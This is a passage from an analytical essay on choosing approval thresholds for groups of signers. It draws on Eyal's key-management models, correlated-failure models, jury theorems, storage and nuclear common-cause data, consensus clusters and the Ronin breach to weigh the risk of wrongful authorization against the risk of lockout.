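A cleverer rule for eight signers can avoid the increase but cannot do better than 4-of-7. If the first seven signers split four to three over a command, the four are probably right, since each signer is more likely to be sound than turned. The eighth signer can at most turn this into a tie, which is no evidence for either side, so her vote is never a good reason to overturn the first seven signers' decision. The best rule for eight therefore either ignores one signer or uses someone's vote to break ties.

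This depends on theft being the only fault. The seven officials are unreachable far more often than they are captured, so an eighth signer does help them. With 2% captured and R = 10, going from 4-of-7 to 4-of-8 cuts the expected harm from 0.73 to 0.47.

Eyal also found that using more keys can make up for each key being less reliable. If theft has a probability of 1%, seven keys that each have a 3% chance of being lost fail less than a tenth as often as three keys that each have a 1% chance. He describes six executives holding six keys as a realistic arrangement for a financial firm, but notes that a larger group may include people the firm trusts less.

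### Signers who fail in different ways

Asymmetric rules are more useful when the signers differ. Eyal compared sets of three keys, each with a 10% chance of a fault, and varied the kind of fault.

| Faults (10% in total for each key) | Best rule | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three: loss only | Any one key | 0.1% |
| All three: leakage only | All three keys | 0.1% |
| All three: half loss, half leakage | Any two keys | 1.45% |
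| All three: theft only | Any two keys | 2.8% |
| Two half and half, the third leakage only | The third key plus either of the others | 1.2% |
| Two half and half, the third loss only | The third key alone, or the other two together | 1.2% |

Assigning the whole 10% to theft gives the highest failure probability, 28 times that of assigning it all to loss. If all signers fail in the same way, other than by theft, a rule at one extreme (one approval or all n) works very well.

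The last two rows suggest different roles for different officials. A duty officer who always answers but is easy to deceive is like a key that can only leak. Her approval should be required, because a command she hasn't approved probably has something wrong with it, but it should never be enough on its own. An incorruptible judge who is often out of reach is like a key that can only be lost. Her approval is enough on its own, and the lack of it is only weak evidence against a command.

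### Which rules can be best

Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, ask whether a more elaborate procedure could beat all such rules. Instead of just counting keys, a system might ask the person claiming to be the owner a series of questions, or make random choices. They consider any system that must tell an owner from an attacker when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A scenario specifies which credentials the owner and the attacker each have, and one procedure dominates another if it succeeds in every scenario where the other does.

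Their first theorem is that a plain list of quorums dominates every procedure. The proof strips away the extra features one at a time:

1. Conversation doesn't help. The system cannot tell a silent owner from one whose messages are slow. If it would ever let the attacker in because the owner hadn't answered, a long enough delay could make that happen to an owner with all the right credentials. So it can decide from a single message from either side.
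2. The only useful content of that message is proof of which credentials the sender has, because an attacker can copy anything else.
3. Random choices can be replaced by fixed ones without losing any scenario in which the procedure is certain to succeed.
4. Extra credentials never hurt the sender, so what is left is a list of quorums.

The second theorem is that no such list dominates another, apart from the useless rules that accept everyone or no one. Take two signers, A and B, and compare requiring both with requiring only A. If the plotters have captured A and both signers would still approve a lawful command, requiring both succeeds and requiring only A fails. If B is unreachable and A is sound, the results are reversed. The same holds for any two different rules, since adding a quorum gives both sides another way to succeed.

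No one can therefore rule out an approval rule, whether 4-of-7 or an odd-looking alternative, without estimating how likely the various faults are. However, the theorem does not show that every rule is best for some realistic set of probabilities, because the scenario in which a rule does best may be very unlikely.

Mouallem and Eyal also wrote a faster search, which starts with the most likely scenarios and stops when the rest could not improve the result by more than a chosen margin. Seven credentials have 16,384 scenarios, but the 100 most likely account for over 95% of the probability if each credential has a 5% chance of loss, 3% of leakage and 1% of theft. The search handled up to 12 credentials.

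Weak credentials can be useful. Suppose an owner has two strong keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leakage. Requiring both fails about 2% of the time. Now add a password that the owner forgets 30% of the time but nobody else can guess, and let it unlock the wallet by itself. The failure probability falls to 0.6%, or to 0.2% with a second such password. (Mouallem and Eyal give 0.6% for two passwords, but their own rule and probabilities yield that figure for one.) Credentials that leak easily but never get lost, such as the answers to security questions, help if the system requires them along with half of the strong ones. Many websites instead accepted the answers in place of a password.

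The password result is hard to apply to people because it assumes that the weak credential never leaks. Suppose the seven officials, with 2% turned and R = 10, add an eighth person who is unreachable 30% of the time and whose approval alone authorizes a command. Lockout falls from 0.54% to 0.16%, but the plotters now need to capture only her. Adding her reduces total harm only if the chance of capturing her is below about 0.04%, or one attempt in 2,700. She would have to be more than 100 times as hard to capture as the others, even though the plotters would know to target her.

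The two theorems also apply only to systems that cannot count on hearing from a signer within any fixed time. In *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication*, Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2024) study systems that can, such as a bank that emails a customer about a transfer and gives her time to cancel it. Conversation does help there, and they found three new types of procedure that no other procedure dominates. An approval rule that gives signers time to object is also a system of this kind.

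### What the results assume

Eyal's model assumes that faults in different keys are independent. He lists this as a limitation, since an owner may keep two keys in the same place and two employees may defect together. The model also represents gradual losses and leaks with a single set of probabilities for when the owner wants to use the wallet.

More basically, it assumes that the owner knows those probabilities. Eyal says that studies of how often people lose keys, or have them stolen, are "critically missing", and he suspects from how often wallets fail that users underestimate the risk. Two years later, Mouallem and Eyal still knew of no public statistics. They got qualitatively similar results with other combinations of probabilities, which gives some reassurance about the shape of the best rules but doesn't help establish the actual failure rates.

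For government signers, the four-state model adds one more unknown, the share of captured officials who would be turned rather than coerced. If R is 10, four of seven is the best threshold whether none or all of the captured officials are turned. But if R is 1, the best threshold drops from four to three once the chance of being turned reaches about 1%.

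## How does correlation among signers change the odds?

The calculations so far treat each official's capture as a separate roll of the dice. Officials in one government are likely to share a security service, an email system and political superiors, so an attacker who has captured one of them may well find the others easier. The usual measure of this tendency is the pairwise correlation, rho. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, defines it for jurors' votes, and the same definition works for captures. If every signer has the same capture probability p, the probability that an attacker captures two particular signers is

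p² + rho × p × (1 − p).

The probability of capturing both signers is p² if rho is 0, as under independence, and p if rho is 1, because the attacker then always captures both or neither. If rho is 0.1 for the seven officials, another round figure chosen for simple arithmetic, the probability of capturing two particular officials is 0.725% instead of 0.25%. Once an attacker has captured one official, the chance of capturing any given other one rises from 5% to 14.5%.

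A correlation of 0.1 looks small enough to ignore. Its effect on a 4-of-7 rule depends on what causes it.

### One event that captures everyone

The simplest correlated model adds a common shock, a single event that captures all seven officials at once, such as a forged message that fools everyone or a faction that seizes a meeting of the whole group. The shock happens with probability s. If it doesn't, the attacker has to capture the officials one at a time, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability r.

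Two conditions determine s and r. Each official must still have a 5% chance of capture in total, so s + (1 − s) × r = 5%. Each pair must have a 0.725% chance, so s + (1 − s) × r² = 0.725%. The solution is

r = p × (1 − rho) = 4.5%

s = rho × p / (1 − p + rho × p) = 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.52%.

With a threshold of four, the attacker succeeds if the shock happens (0.52%) or, without the shock, if they capture four or more officials one at a time (0.013%). Wrongful authorization therefore has a probability of 0.54%, about 28 times the 0.019% under independence. Raising the threshold to five removes nearly all of the 0.013%, but even requiring unanimity leaves the probability at 0.52%.

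Nuclear safety engineers use almost the same calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment such as pumps and generators. They split a component's failure probability into a share from failures that affect it alone and a share, beta, from failures that affect every component of its kind together. In the seven-signer example, beta is 0.52 / 5, or about 10.5%. When failures are rare, beta and rho are nearly equal.

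### A capture probability that varies

Correlation can also arise without any event that captures everyone. Some attempts come from amateurs in calm times, and others from a security service during an emergency. Even if the officials respond independently within each attempt, captures will cluster if every official is more likely to be captured in some attempts than in others. One capture is therefore evidence that the attempt is one of the dangerous ones.

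The beta-binomial model represents this by drawing the capture probability afresh for each attempt from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then applying the binomial formula. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed it for systems that run several versions of the same program so that one version's error need not be fatal. (Despite the name, the model has nothing to do with the beta factor.)

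Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the curve. To get an average of p and a pairwise correlation of rho, they must be

a = p × (1 − rho) / rho = 0.45

b = (1 − p) × (1 − rho) / rho = 8.55.

Under this curve, each official has less than a 1% chance of capture in about 36% of attempts and more than a 20% chance in about 5% of attempts.

One can calculate the results without drawing the curve, because each capture raises the chance of the next by a simple rule. The chance of capturing a given official is a / (a + b) = 0.45 / 9, or 5%. After one capture, the chance for another official is 1.45 / 10, after two it is 2.45 / 11, and so on, adding one to the top and one to the bottom each time. Each official who holds out adds one to the bottom only. The probability of capturing all seven is therefore

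0.45/9 × 1.45/10 × 2.45/11 × 3.45/12 × 4.45/13 × 5.45/14 × 6.45/15,

or about 0.003%. For four particular officials out of seven, the product is the four capture terms times the chances that the other three hold out, 8.55/13 × 9.55/14 × 10.55/15. Multiplying by the 35 ways to choose the four gives 0.51% for exactly four captures. Five or more captures add 0.16%, so the probability of wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 is 0.67%.

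### Why the correlation doesn't settle the answer

Both models have p = 5% and rho = 0.1, but they give very different results at high thresholds. The table shows the probability of wrongful authorization. Its last column gives the highest probability possible at these values, whatever causes the correlation.

| Threshold m | Independence | Common shock | Beta-binomial | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
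| 1 | 30.2% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.80% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.54% | 0.67% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.52% | 0.16% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 0.52% | 0.027% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.00000008% | 0.52% | 0.003% | 0.73% |

Requiring more than four approvals barely reduces the risk if the common-shock model is right, but if the beta-binomial model is right, each additional approval cuts it by a factor of four or more.

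The two models give the same probabilities for any pair of signers but differ from the third signer on. Once an attacker has captured two signers, the chance that a given third is also captured is 73% in the common-shock model, because a shock is by then the most likely explanation, and 22% in the beta-binomial model. After three captures, the chance for a fourth is 98% in the common-shock model and 29% in the beta-binomial model.

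Counting pairs gives the last column for thresholds of two or more. Seven officials form 21 pairs, each with a 0.725% chance of capture, so an attempt captures 0.152 pairs on average. An attempt that captures four or more officials captures at least six pairs, so at most 0.152 / 6, or 2.5%, of attempts can do this. The attacker might also never capture more than three officials, which would make wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 impossible. So p and rho alone only establish that the probability of wrongful authorization is between zero and 2.5%. *Exact bounds on the probability of at least k successes in n* (Zaigraev and Kaniovski, 2010) solves the general problem and finds a similar kind of range. It also shows that the lowest possible value can be above zero. For the seven officials, a threshold of two gives a probability of at least 0.725%.

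The binomial calculation can be wrong even when the correlation between officials is zero. Suppose an attacker captures exactly one official, chosen at random, in 31.5% of attempts, exactly four in 0.875% of attempts, and none in the rest. Each official has a 5% chance of capture and each pair has a 0.25% chance, so every pair is independent. The 4-of-7 rule fails in 0.875% of attempts, about 45 times as often as the binomial formula gives and more often than in either correlated model. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, study how far such probabilities can differ from the binomial values when only the pairs are independent.

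That pattern of captures is more realistic than it looks, because an attacker who knows that the threshold is four has a reason to capture exactly four officials. A fifth would add a risk of exposure but no extra power. None of these models covers an attacker who adapts to the rule, since they hold the distribution of captures fixed while m varies.

A full description of the dependence among signers needs correlations among triples, quadruples and larger sets as well as pairs. Kaniovski gives the count as 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is 120 for seven signers, and only 21 of those concern pairs. In 1961 the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur showed how to construct the whole distribution from these correlations, and proposed simplifying the problem by setting all those above pairs to zero. With p = 5% and rho = 0.1, this shortcut gives a wrongful authorization probability of 0.22% for 4-of-7 and 0.012% for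 5-of-7. The 5-of-7 figure is 13 times lower than the beta-binomial model gives with the same inputs, and 45 times lower than the common-shock model gives. The shortcut fails when correlation is strong, because some of its probabilities become negative. For seven signers with p = 5%, this happens at any rho above 0.19.

### Lockout

The same two models apply to absence. A common shock might be a network failure or an attack on the building where the officials work, and the chance that an official is out of reach may simply be higher during a holiday or a war. With q = 10% and rho = 0.1, the shock has a probability of about 1.1% and each official is otherwise unavailable 9% of the time. The beta-binomial model has a = 0.9 and b = 8.1. The lockout probabilities are:

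| Threshold m | Independence | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 1.1% | 0.012% |
| 2 | 0.0006% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.018% | 1.1% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 48.9% | 43.1% |

Correlation makes lockout more likely at every threshold up to five. At seven, where a single absence blocks a command, it makes lockout less likely because it concentrates absences into fewer occasions and leaves more occasions with nobody missing. Similarly, correlation makes wrongful authorization less likely at a threshold of one, so the probabilities in the top row of the earlier table fall from 30.2% to 27.9% and 24.1%.

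### How the best threshold moves

The next table combines the two kinds of failure into total expected harm, on the same scale as before, where blocking every lawful command counts as 100. In every column, thresholds of one and two cause much more expected harm than the best threshold.

| Threshold m | R = 10, common shock | R = 10, beta-binomial | R = 1,000, common shock | R = 1,000, beta-binomial |
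|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.11 | 24.4 | 801 | 2,387 |
| 4 | 6.64 | 8.81 | 538 | 672 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 8.11 | 527 | 164 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 537 | 45.0 |
| 7 | 54.1 | 43.1 | 572 | 45.7 |

With common shocks, the best thresholds are four for R = 10 and five for R = 1,000, the same as under independence. With the beta-binomial model, they are five and six. Either way, the harm is much greater than under independence. At R = 10, the harm under the best rule is 6.64 or 8.11 units instead of 0.47.

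Like a bypass of the approval rule, the common shock adds almost the same harm at every threshold, so it barely affects which threshold is best. At R = 1,000, the shock accounts for 524 of the 527 units of harm. A government in that position would gain far more by finding and removing whatever could capture all seven officials than by adjusting m.

In the beta-binomial model, extra approvals still stop many attempts, and they are worth more because multiple captures are much more common. The pattern of captures determines the best thresholds here. They are still five and six if captures follow the beta-binomial model and absences come from shocks, but four and five if captures come from shocks and absences follow the beta-binomial model.

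Correlation also makes the best threshold depend more on the cost ratio, R. Under independence, four is the best threshold for any R from 0.72 to 122. In the beta-binomial model, four is best only from 0.9 to 8.6, five from 8.6 to 85, six from 85 to about 1,030, and unanimity above that. A tenfold change in R moves the best threshold by about one signer in this model, compared with less than half a signer under independence.

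When R is 1,000, wrongly assuming common shocks adds much more harm than wrongly assuming the beta-binomial model. Officials who require five approvals because they expect common shocks would suffer 164 units of harm instead of 45 if the beta-binomial model were right. Officials who require six because they believe the beta-binomial model would suffer 537 instead of 527 if the common-shock model were right. When R is 10, requiring four or five approvals leads to similar harm under both models.

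### The effective number of signers

A common shorthand turns n correlated signers into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho).

Seven signers with a correlation of rho = 0.1 count as 7 / 1.6, or about 4.4, independent signers. The formula comes from the variance of the share of signers that an attacker captures, which measures how much the share typically differs from its average of 5%. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1) × rho, which is 1.6 for seven signers, so the variance is the same as for 4.4 independent signers. The effective number of independent signers never exceeds 1 / rho, which is 10 here, however many signers one adds.

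The shorthand is a useful warning that a hundred officials who share weaknesses may be equivalent to fewer than ten who don't, but it gives badly wrong failure probabilities. With a threshold of three, the probability of wrongful authorization would be 0.048% for four independent signers and 0.12% for five, whereas the correlated models give 0.54% and 0.67% for 4-of-7.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. The table keeps the threshold at four sevenths of the signers.

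| Rule | Effective number | Independence | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 4.4 | 0.019% | 0.54% | 0.67% |
| 8-of-14 | 6.1 | 0.000009% | 0.52% | 0.19% |
| Unlimited group | 10 | 0 | 0.52% | 0.014% |

Doubling the group cuts the risk by a factor of more than 2,000 under independence and 3.5 in the beta-binomial model, but hardly reduces it with a common shock. An unlimited group is supposedly equivalent to ten independent signers, and a 6-of-10 rule for ten independent signers has a 0.0003% chance of failing. The beta-binomial figure is about 50 times that, and the common-shock figure about 1,900 times. Variance mostly reflects common outcomes, such as whether an attacker captures no officials or one. A threshold of four is far above the average of 0.35 captures, and two distributions with the same variance can give very different probabilities that far out.

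### Juries with correlated votes

Political scientists met the same difficulty with juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if every juror is more likely to be right than wrong and all vote independently, a majority of an odd-sized jury is more likely to be right than any one juror. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. But jurors hear the same evidence and often share the same prejudices, so their votes are not independent.

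Krishna Ladha showed in the early 1990s that the theorem can still hold when jurors' votes are correlated, if the correlation is weak enough. According to Kaniovski, Ladha's 1992 result sets an upper limit on the average correlation between jurors, and the limit falls as the jury gets larger. That fits the table above. If the correlation stays at 0.1 while the group grows, the majority's chance of being right may never approach certainty. Ladha later obtained stronger results for interchangeable jurors and for several specific distributions.

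Kaniovski proved two theorems about interchangeable jurors that appear to contradict each other. In one, he used Bahadur's shortcut and found that positive correlation always makes a competent majority less reliable, and that a larger jury can be worse than a smaller one. If each juror is right 75% of the time and rho is 0.25, his formula gives a 77.3% chance of a correct majority for three jurors, 76.5% for five and 75.6% for seven. In the other, he chose a distribution close to the independent one by a least-squares measure and found that correlation makes no difference to a simple majority.

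Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about the higher correlations, which p and rho don't specify. Kaniovski gives an example with three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with rho = 0.2. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With the correlation, Bahadur's shortcut gives 78.8%, the least-squares method gives 84.4%, and the most random distribution consistent with the inputs gives 80.4%. Using linear programming, he found that the true figure could be between 70% and 90%. At 70%, one juror would do better than the majority of three. So p and rho alone don't determine whether a committee of signers is right more often than a single official.

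Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) found in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* that, for interchangeable jurors, there is a quota at which the chance of a correct verdict doesn't depend on rho. Positive correlation makes correct verdicts less likely under any lower quota and more likely under any higher one. The seven-signer tables follow the same pattern. Under 1-of-7, a wrongful command is blocked only if all seven officials refuse, which is the highest possible quota for the right outcome, so correlation makes blocking it more likely. Under 4-of-7, four refusals are enough, and correlation makes blocking it less likely.

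This quota is attractive to a designer who does not know the value of rho. *A note on the probability of at least k successes in n* explains that engineers can predict the reliability of a correlation-robust system with the ordinary binomial formula, but that the design least sensitive to correlation may not be the most reliable. Kaniovski and Zaigraev likewise found that a jury can do worse under the robust quota than under a simple majority. Signers also make two kinds of mistake, with different probabilities, so a threshold that neutralizes correlation among captures will not generally neutralize it among absences.

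### Correlated failures in storage systems

Storage engineers have done more than political scientists to fit correlated models to real failures. They often split a file into n pieces on different computers so that any m pieces can restore it, much like Shamir's key. The file becomes unavailable when fewer than m pieces are reachable, which corresponds to lockout. Bakkaloglu and colleagues studied correlated failures in such systems in 2002, using records from desktop computers and web servers, but for at most ten disks. Nath, Yu and colleagues studied the question for hundreds of machines in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (2006).

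They used three sets of failure records: an average of 277 research computers on a network called PlanetLab, 130 public web servers, and a smaller research network of about 30 machines. In each set, the probability of a failure event fell steeply with its size for small events and much more slowly for large ones. They suggested that local problems such as unstable machines cause most of the small events, while attacks, software bugs and large network outages cause the large ones. Once such a problem has reached many machines, it can easily reach others.

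Their model adds two exponential curves, one for each kind of event. When it is fitted to the web servers, 0.12% of events belong to the slow curve, on which an event is only 2% less likely for each additional machine it affects, compared with 60% on the other curve. A common shock is the extreme case of a slow curve because it always reaches every machine, whereas the web server failures varied in size.

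Planning for only one size of correlated failure can produce too little redundancy or too much. *Glacier*, by Haeberlen, Mislove and Druschel, describes a storage system built to survive massive correlated failures. According to Nath and colleagues, it planned for a single worst case in which a fixed fraction of all machines fail together. They compared that method with the web server records and found that no choice of the fraction worked. If designers assumed that 45% of machines could fail, the method recommended 6-of-32 for 99.99999% availability, but this rule achieved little more than 99.999%. If they assumed 65%, it recommended 6-of-31 for 99.9% availability, although 6-of-9 would have been enough.

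Nath and colleagues also found that when the threshold was half the machines, adding more soon brought little further benefit. Going from 10-of-20 to 30-of-60 reduced unavailability by a factor of less than about three. This slowdown appeared in simulations that combined frequent small failure events with rare large ones, but not in those where every event had the same size. Extra machines quickly protect against the small events, so the large ones then cause most of the unavailability.

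Correlation could reverse the ranking of two designs. When failures were independent, 1-of-4 was unavailable about 30 times as often as 8-of-16. At the level of correlation in the web server data, 8-of-16 was unavailable about 100 times as often as 1-of-4. The paper concluded that designers should never use a calculation that assumes independence to choose between systems, and that correlation does the most damage to rules with a large m.

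That advice concerns only availability, and following it is acceptable in a storage system. The group's system, IrisStore, kept seven copies of each item and needed to reach two of them. It was available 99.927% of the time over eight months on PlanetLab, against a target of 99.9%. Its designers accepted a small risk of reading out-of-date data in exchange for the low threshold. With seven officials, a 2-of-7 rule would carry a 4.2% or 7.7% probability of wrongful authorization, depending on the model.

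About 99% of the failure events in the storage data were small, and pairs of machines that had often failed together in small events tended to do so again. In large events, a pair's past failures together did not predict its future ones. Spreading the pieces of a file across machines with no history of failing together therefore gave almost no improvement, because large events caused nearly all of the unavailability. Deleting every small event from the web server records left the unavailability of a 16-of-32 system at 0.03%. A government that estimated rho from officials' everyday absences could face the same problem, because it would have plenty of data about missed calls and sick days but almost none about events that would remove four signers at once.

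## How often do supposedly independent safeguards fail together?

The correlation of 0.1 for the seven officials was a round number. Nobody has counted how often government signers go missing or give in together, so a better figure has to come from other kinds of safeguards. The best counts of joint failures are for computer programs and nuclear plant equipment. For servers, cryptographic keys and guards, the evidence is mostly arguments and individual cases.

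### Separately written programs

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to protect critical software. Several people write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on every answer. The method assumes that people who work separately make separate mistakes. Airbus used a pair of programs to control the wing flaps of the A310, and the Swedish railways used a pair for signals, before anyone had run an experiment designed to test this assumption.

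Knight and Leveson reported such an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple antimissile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

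Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and the actual count exceeds the expected one by a larger factor when more programs fail together.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Expected tests out of a million, if independent | Observed |
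|---|---|---|
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.45 | 343 |
| Four or more | 0.001 | 361 |

These results give a correlation of only about 0.018 between the failures of two randomly chosen versions. Four or more versions still failed together on hundreds of tests, though independence predicts none.

Voting still helped. Among three versions picked at random, at least two were wrong on an average of 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for a single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently.

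About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programmers at the two universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students had named similar parts as the most difficult.

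Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They said it meant that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

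An experiment can show that programs don't fail independently, but showing that they do is much harder. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. Signers pose the same problem. Under independence, an attacker defeats the 4-of-7 rule about once in 5,200 attempts, and no government will ever see enough attempts to check that. (The programming method itself is back in fashion. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes this to language models, which have made extra versions cheap.)

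For officials, this experiment is relevant mainly to deception, and not at all to threats or bribes. An order that depends on a hard legal question or appears on a confusing screen will probably mislead several of them for the same reason, even if they work for different agencies.

The experiment also used random inputs, whereas an opponent chooses them. On two of the million tests, eight of the 27 versions failed. An opponent who found one of those two cases would defeat a vote among three randomly chosen versions 20% of the time, compared with 0.004% for random inputs. Plotters who can rehearse a forged message on people similar to the signers may be able to find one that fools several signers at once.

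### Backup equipment in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of cases where several of them failed together. An event counts as a common-cause failure if two or more components of the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate within a short period from a shared cause.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) analyzed the records for 2006 to 2020 in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. They counted about 2,189 independent failures and 43 common-cause events among components that failed when called on, such as valves that would not open. They gave less weight to events in which the components were only degraded or the shared cause was doubtful, and they combined the result with a starting estimate based on data from 1997 to 2015. For a group of two components, they estimated that 1.35% of failure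 events disable both, with a 90% range of 0.8% to 2.0%.

A 1.35% share is small, but it accounts for most of the risk of both safeguards failing when individual failures are rare. Suppose each of two valves fails once in a thousand demands. If they failed independently, both would fail once in a million demands. If 1.35% of failure events disable both, both fail about 28 times in a million demands.

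Ma and Kvarfordt also give figures for groups of seven, rescaled from events in groups of other sizes. About 1.1% of failure events disable two or more of the seven, and 0.45% disable four or more, so about two in five shared-cause failures disable a majority. The figures correspond to a pairwise correlation of about 0.017, close to the one in the programming experiment.

We can apply this pattern to the seven officials' absences. The average failure event disables 1.026 components, so if each official is absent 10% of the time, there are 0.7 / 1.026, or about 0.68, absence events per command. If 0.45% of these events remove at least four officials, they cause lockout under 4-of-7 for 0.31% of commands, which is already more than the 0.27% from the binomial formula. Including lockouts caused by smaller events that coincide brings the total to about 0.63%.

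The same pattern would raise the probability of wrongful authorization from 0.019% to about 0.19%, a tenfold increase from a correlation of less than 0.02. The earlier models, which used a correlation of 0.1, gave 0.54% and 0.67%, so they may be too pessimistic if officials' failures are correlated the way pumps' failures are. There is no particular reason to think they are, at least for capture.

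The averages also combine kinds of equipment with very different rates. For air compressors that stop while running, about 0.4% of failure events disable both members of a pair. For the screens that keep debris out of cooling water, the share is 15.3% when extreme environmental conditions clog them. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the shares by cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the share is 1.07% overall but 3.47% when the cause is environmental. This makes sense, since a flood, unlike a worn bearing, affects every pump in the room.

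A war or a network failure can prevent several officials from signing at once, just as a flood can disable several safeguards at once. Important lawful commands are also more likely to be needed at such times.

Common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. The starting estimate for a pair fell from about 4% of failure events with data from 1991–2005 to about 2% with data from 1997–2015. This suggests that shared causes are partly within an organization's control. Ma and Kvarfordt list better maintenance programs, closer monitoring and more varied equipment among the main defenses. But having fewer events makes the remaining risk harder to measure. Ma and colleagues call this one of the biggest challenges for future estimates and suggest that a new method may be necessary. A government that separated its signers well would soon have the same difficulty measuring their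 risk of failing together.

The database covers wear, bad design, weather and human error, but does not list sabotage as a cause. Its figures are a reasonable guide to ordinary absences among officials who share a building and a communications system. An enemy who wants to block a command would try to make several signers unavailable at once, so the figures probably underestimate how often signers would fail together in a crisis. For coercion and bribery, the figures are useful mainly as a reminder that small correlations matter.

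### Clusters of computers

Companies often run copies of the same service on several computers, called nodes, and use a consensus protocol to make the nodes agree on each change. Designers usually promise that the system will work as long as no more than a certain number of nodes fail. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) object that any number of nodes can fail. They want designers to state the probability that the system works, calculated from the failure rates of the actual machines.

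Their example is Raft, a widely used protocol that needs a majority of nodes. A Raft cluster is safe if its nodes agree on what they have recorded, and live if new operations eventually go through. With three nodes that each fail 1% of the time, it is both safe and live 99.97% of the time. Nine nodes that each fail 8% of the time give the same result. If each of the less reliable machines costs a tenth as much, the nine-node cluster costs about a third as much as the three-node one.

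In signer terms, this compares 2-of-3 at q = 1% with 5-of-9 at q = 8%, and the binomial formula reproduces both figures. The figures cover lockout but not capture, because Raft assumes that a faulty node stops working and never sends false messages.

In the same paper, Frank and colleagues write that faults cluster, citing other studies rather than their own measurements. Servers tend to fail around software updates and sudden changes in workload, disks that share vibration or heat show similar faults, and a newly discovered flaw in a type of secure chip exposes every machine that uses it. For simplicity, they assume independence in their own calculation, and they describe modeling correlated failures as an open challenge.

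If a common shock gives both clusters in the example a pairwise failure correlation of 0.02, roughly the level in the program and reactor data, the three good nodes work 99.95% of the time and the nine poor ones 99.80%. The larger cluster then fails four times as often, although the two were equally reliable under independence. This happens because, at a given correlation, a shock that disables every machine is more frequent when the individual machines fail more often.

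For a government, a large group of unreliable signers is a poor substitute for a small group of reliable ones if the same events can stop all of them. Frank and colleagues also found that it helps to know which machines are reliable. In a seven-node cluster, replacing three nodes that fail 8% of the time with nodes that fail 1% of the time raised safety from 99.88% to 99.98%. Requiring every quorum to include a reliable node would raise the chance of keeping the data to 99.994%.

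They suggest extending the idea to trust between organizations, assigning a lower failure probability to a long-standing partner and a higher one to a member from an enemy state, and updating both as the political situation changes. This is close to what a model of signers would need, but nobody has records of officials under pressure comparable to the faults that data centers record every day. An official's reliability can also change because someone has decided to influence her, which doesn't happen to an aging disk.

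### Five keys and one company

In 2022, an attacker stole from the Ronin network, which required approval from five of nine signers. That rule looked strong if key thefts were assumed to be independent. With a 5% chance of theft for each key, an attacker would get at least five keys about once in 30,000 attempts.

Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the official account of the breach, traces it to one employee of Sky Mavis, the company that ran four of the nine validators. Sky Mavis staff were under constant phishing attacks, and one succeeded. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and reach its four validators. The attacker then got the fifth signature through a Sky Mavis server that handled transactions without charging fees, because an old permission that Axie DAO had granted during a busy period still worked.

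So the number of separate obstacles was closer to one than to five. An attacker with a 5% chance of taking over Sky Mavis's systems would have had roughly a 5% chance of stealing the money. Fortune put the loss at around $622 million.

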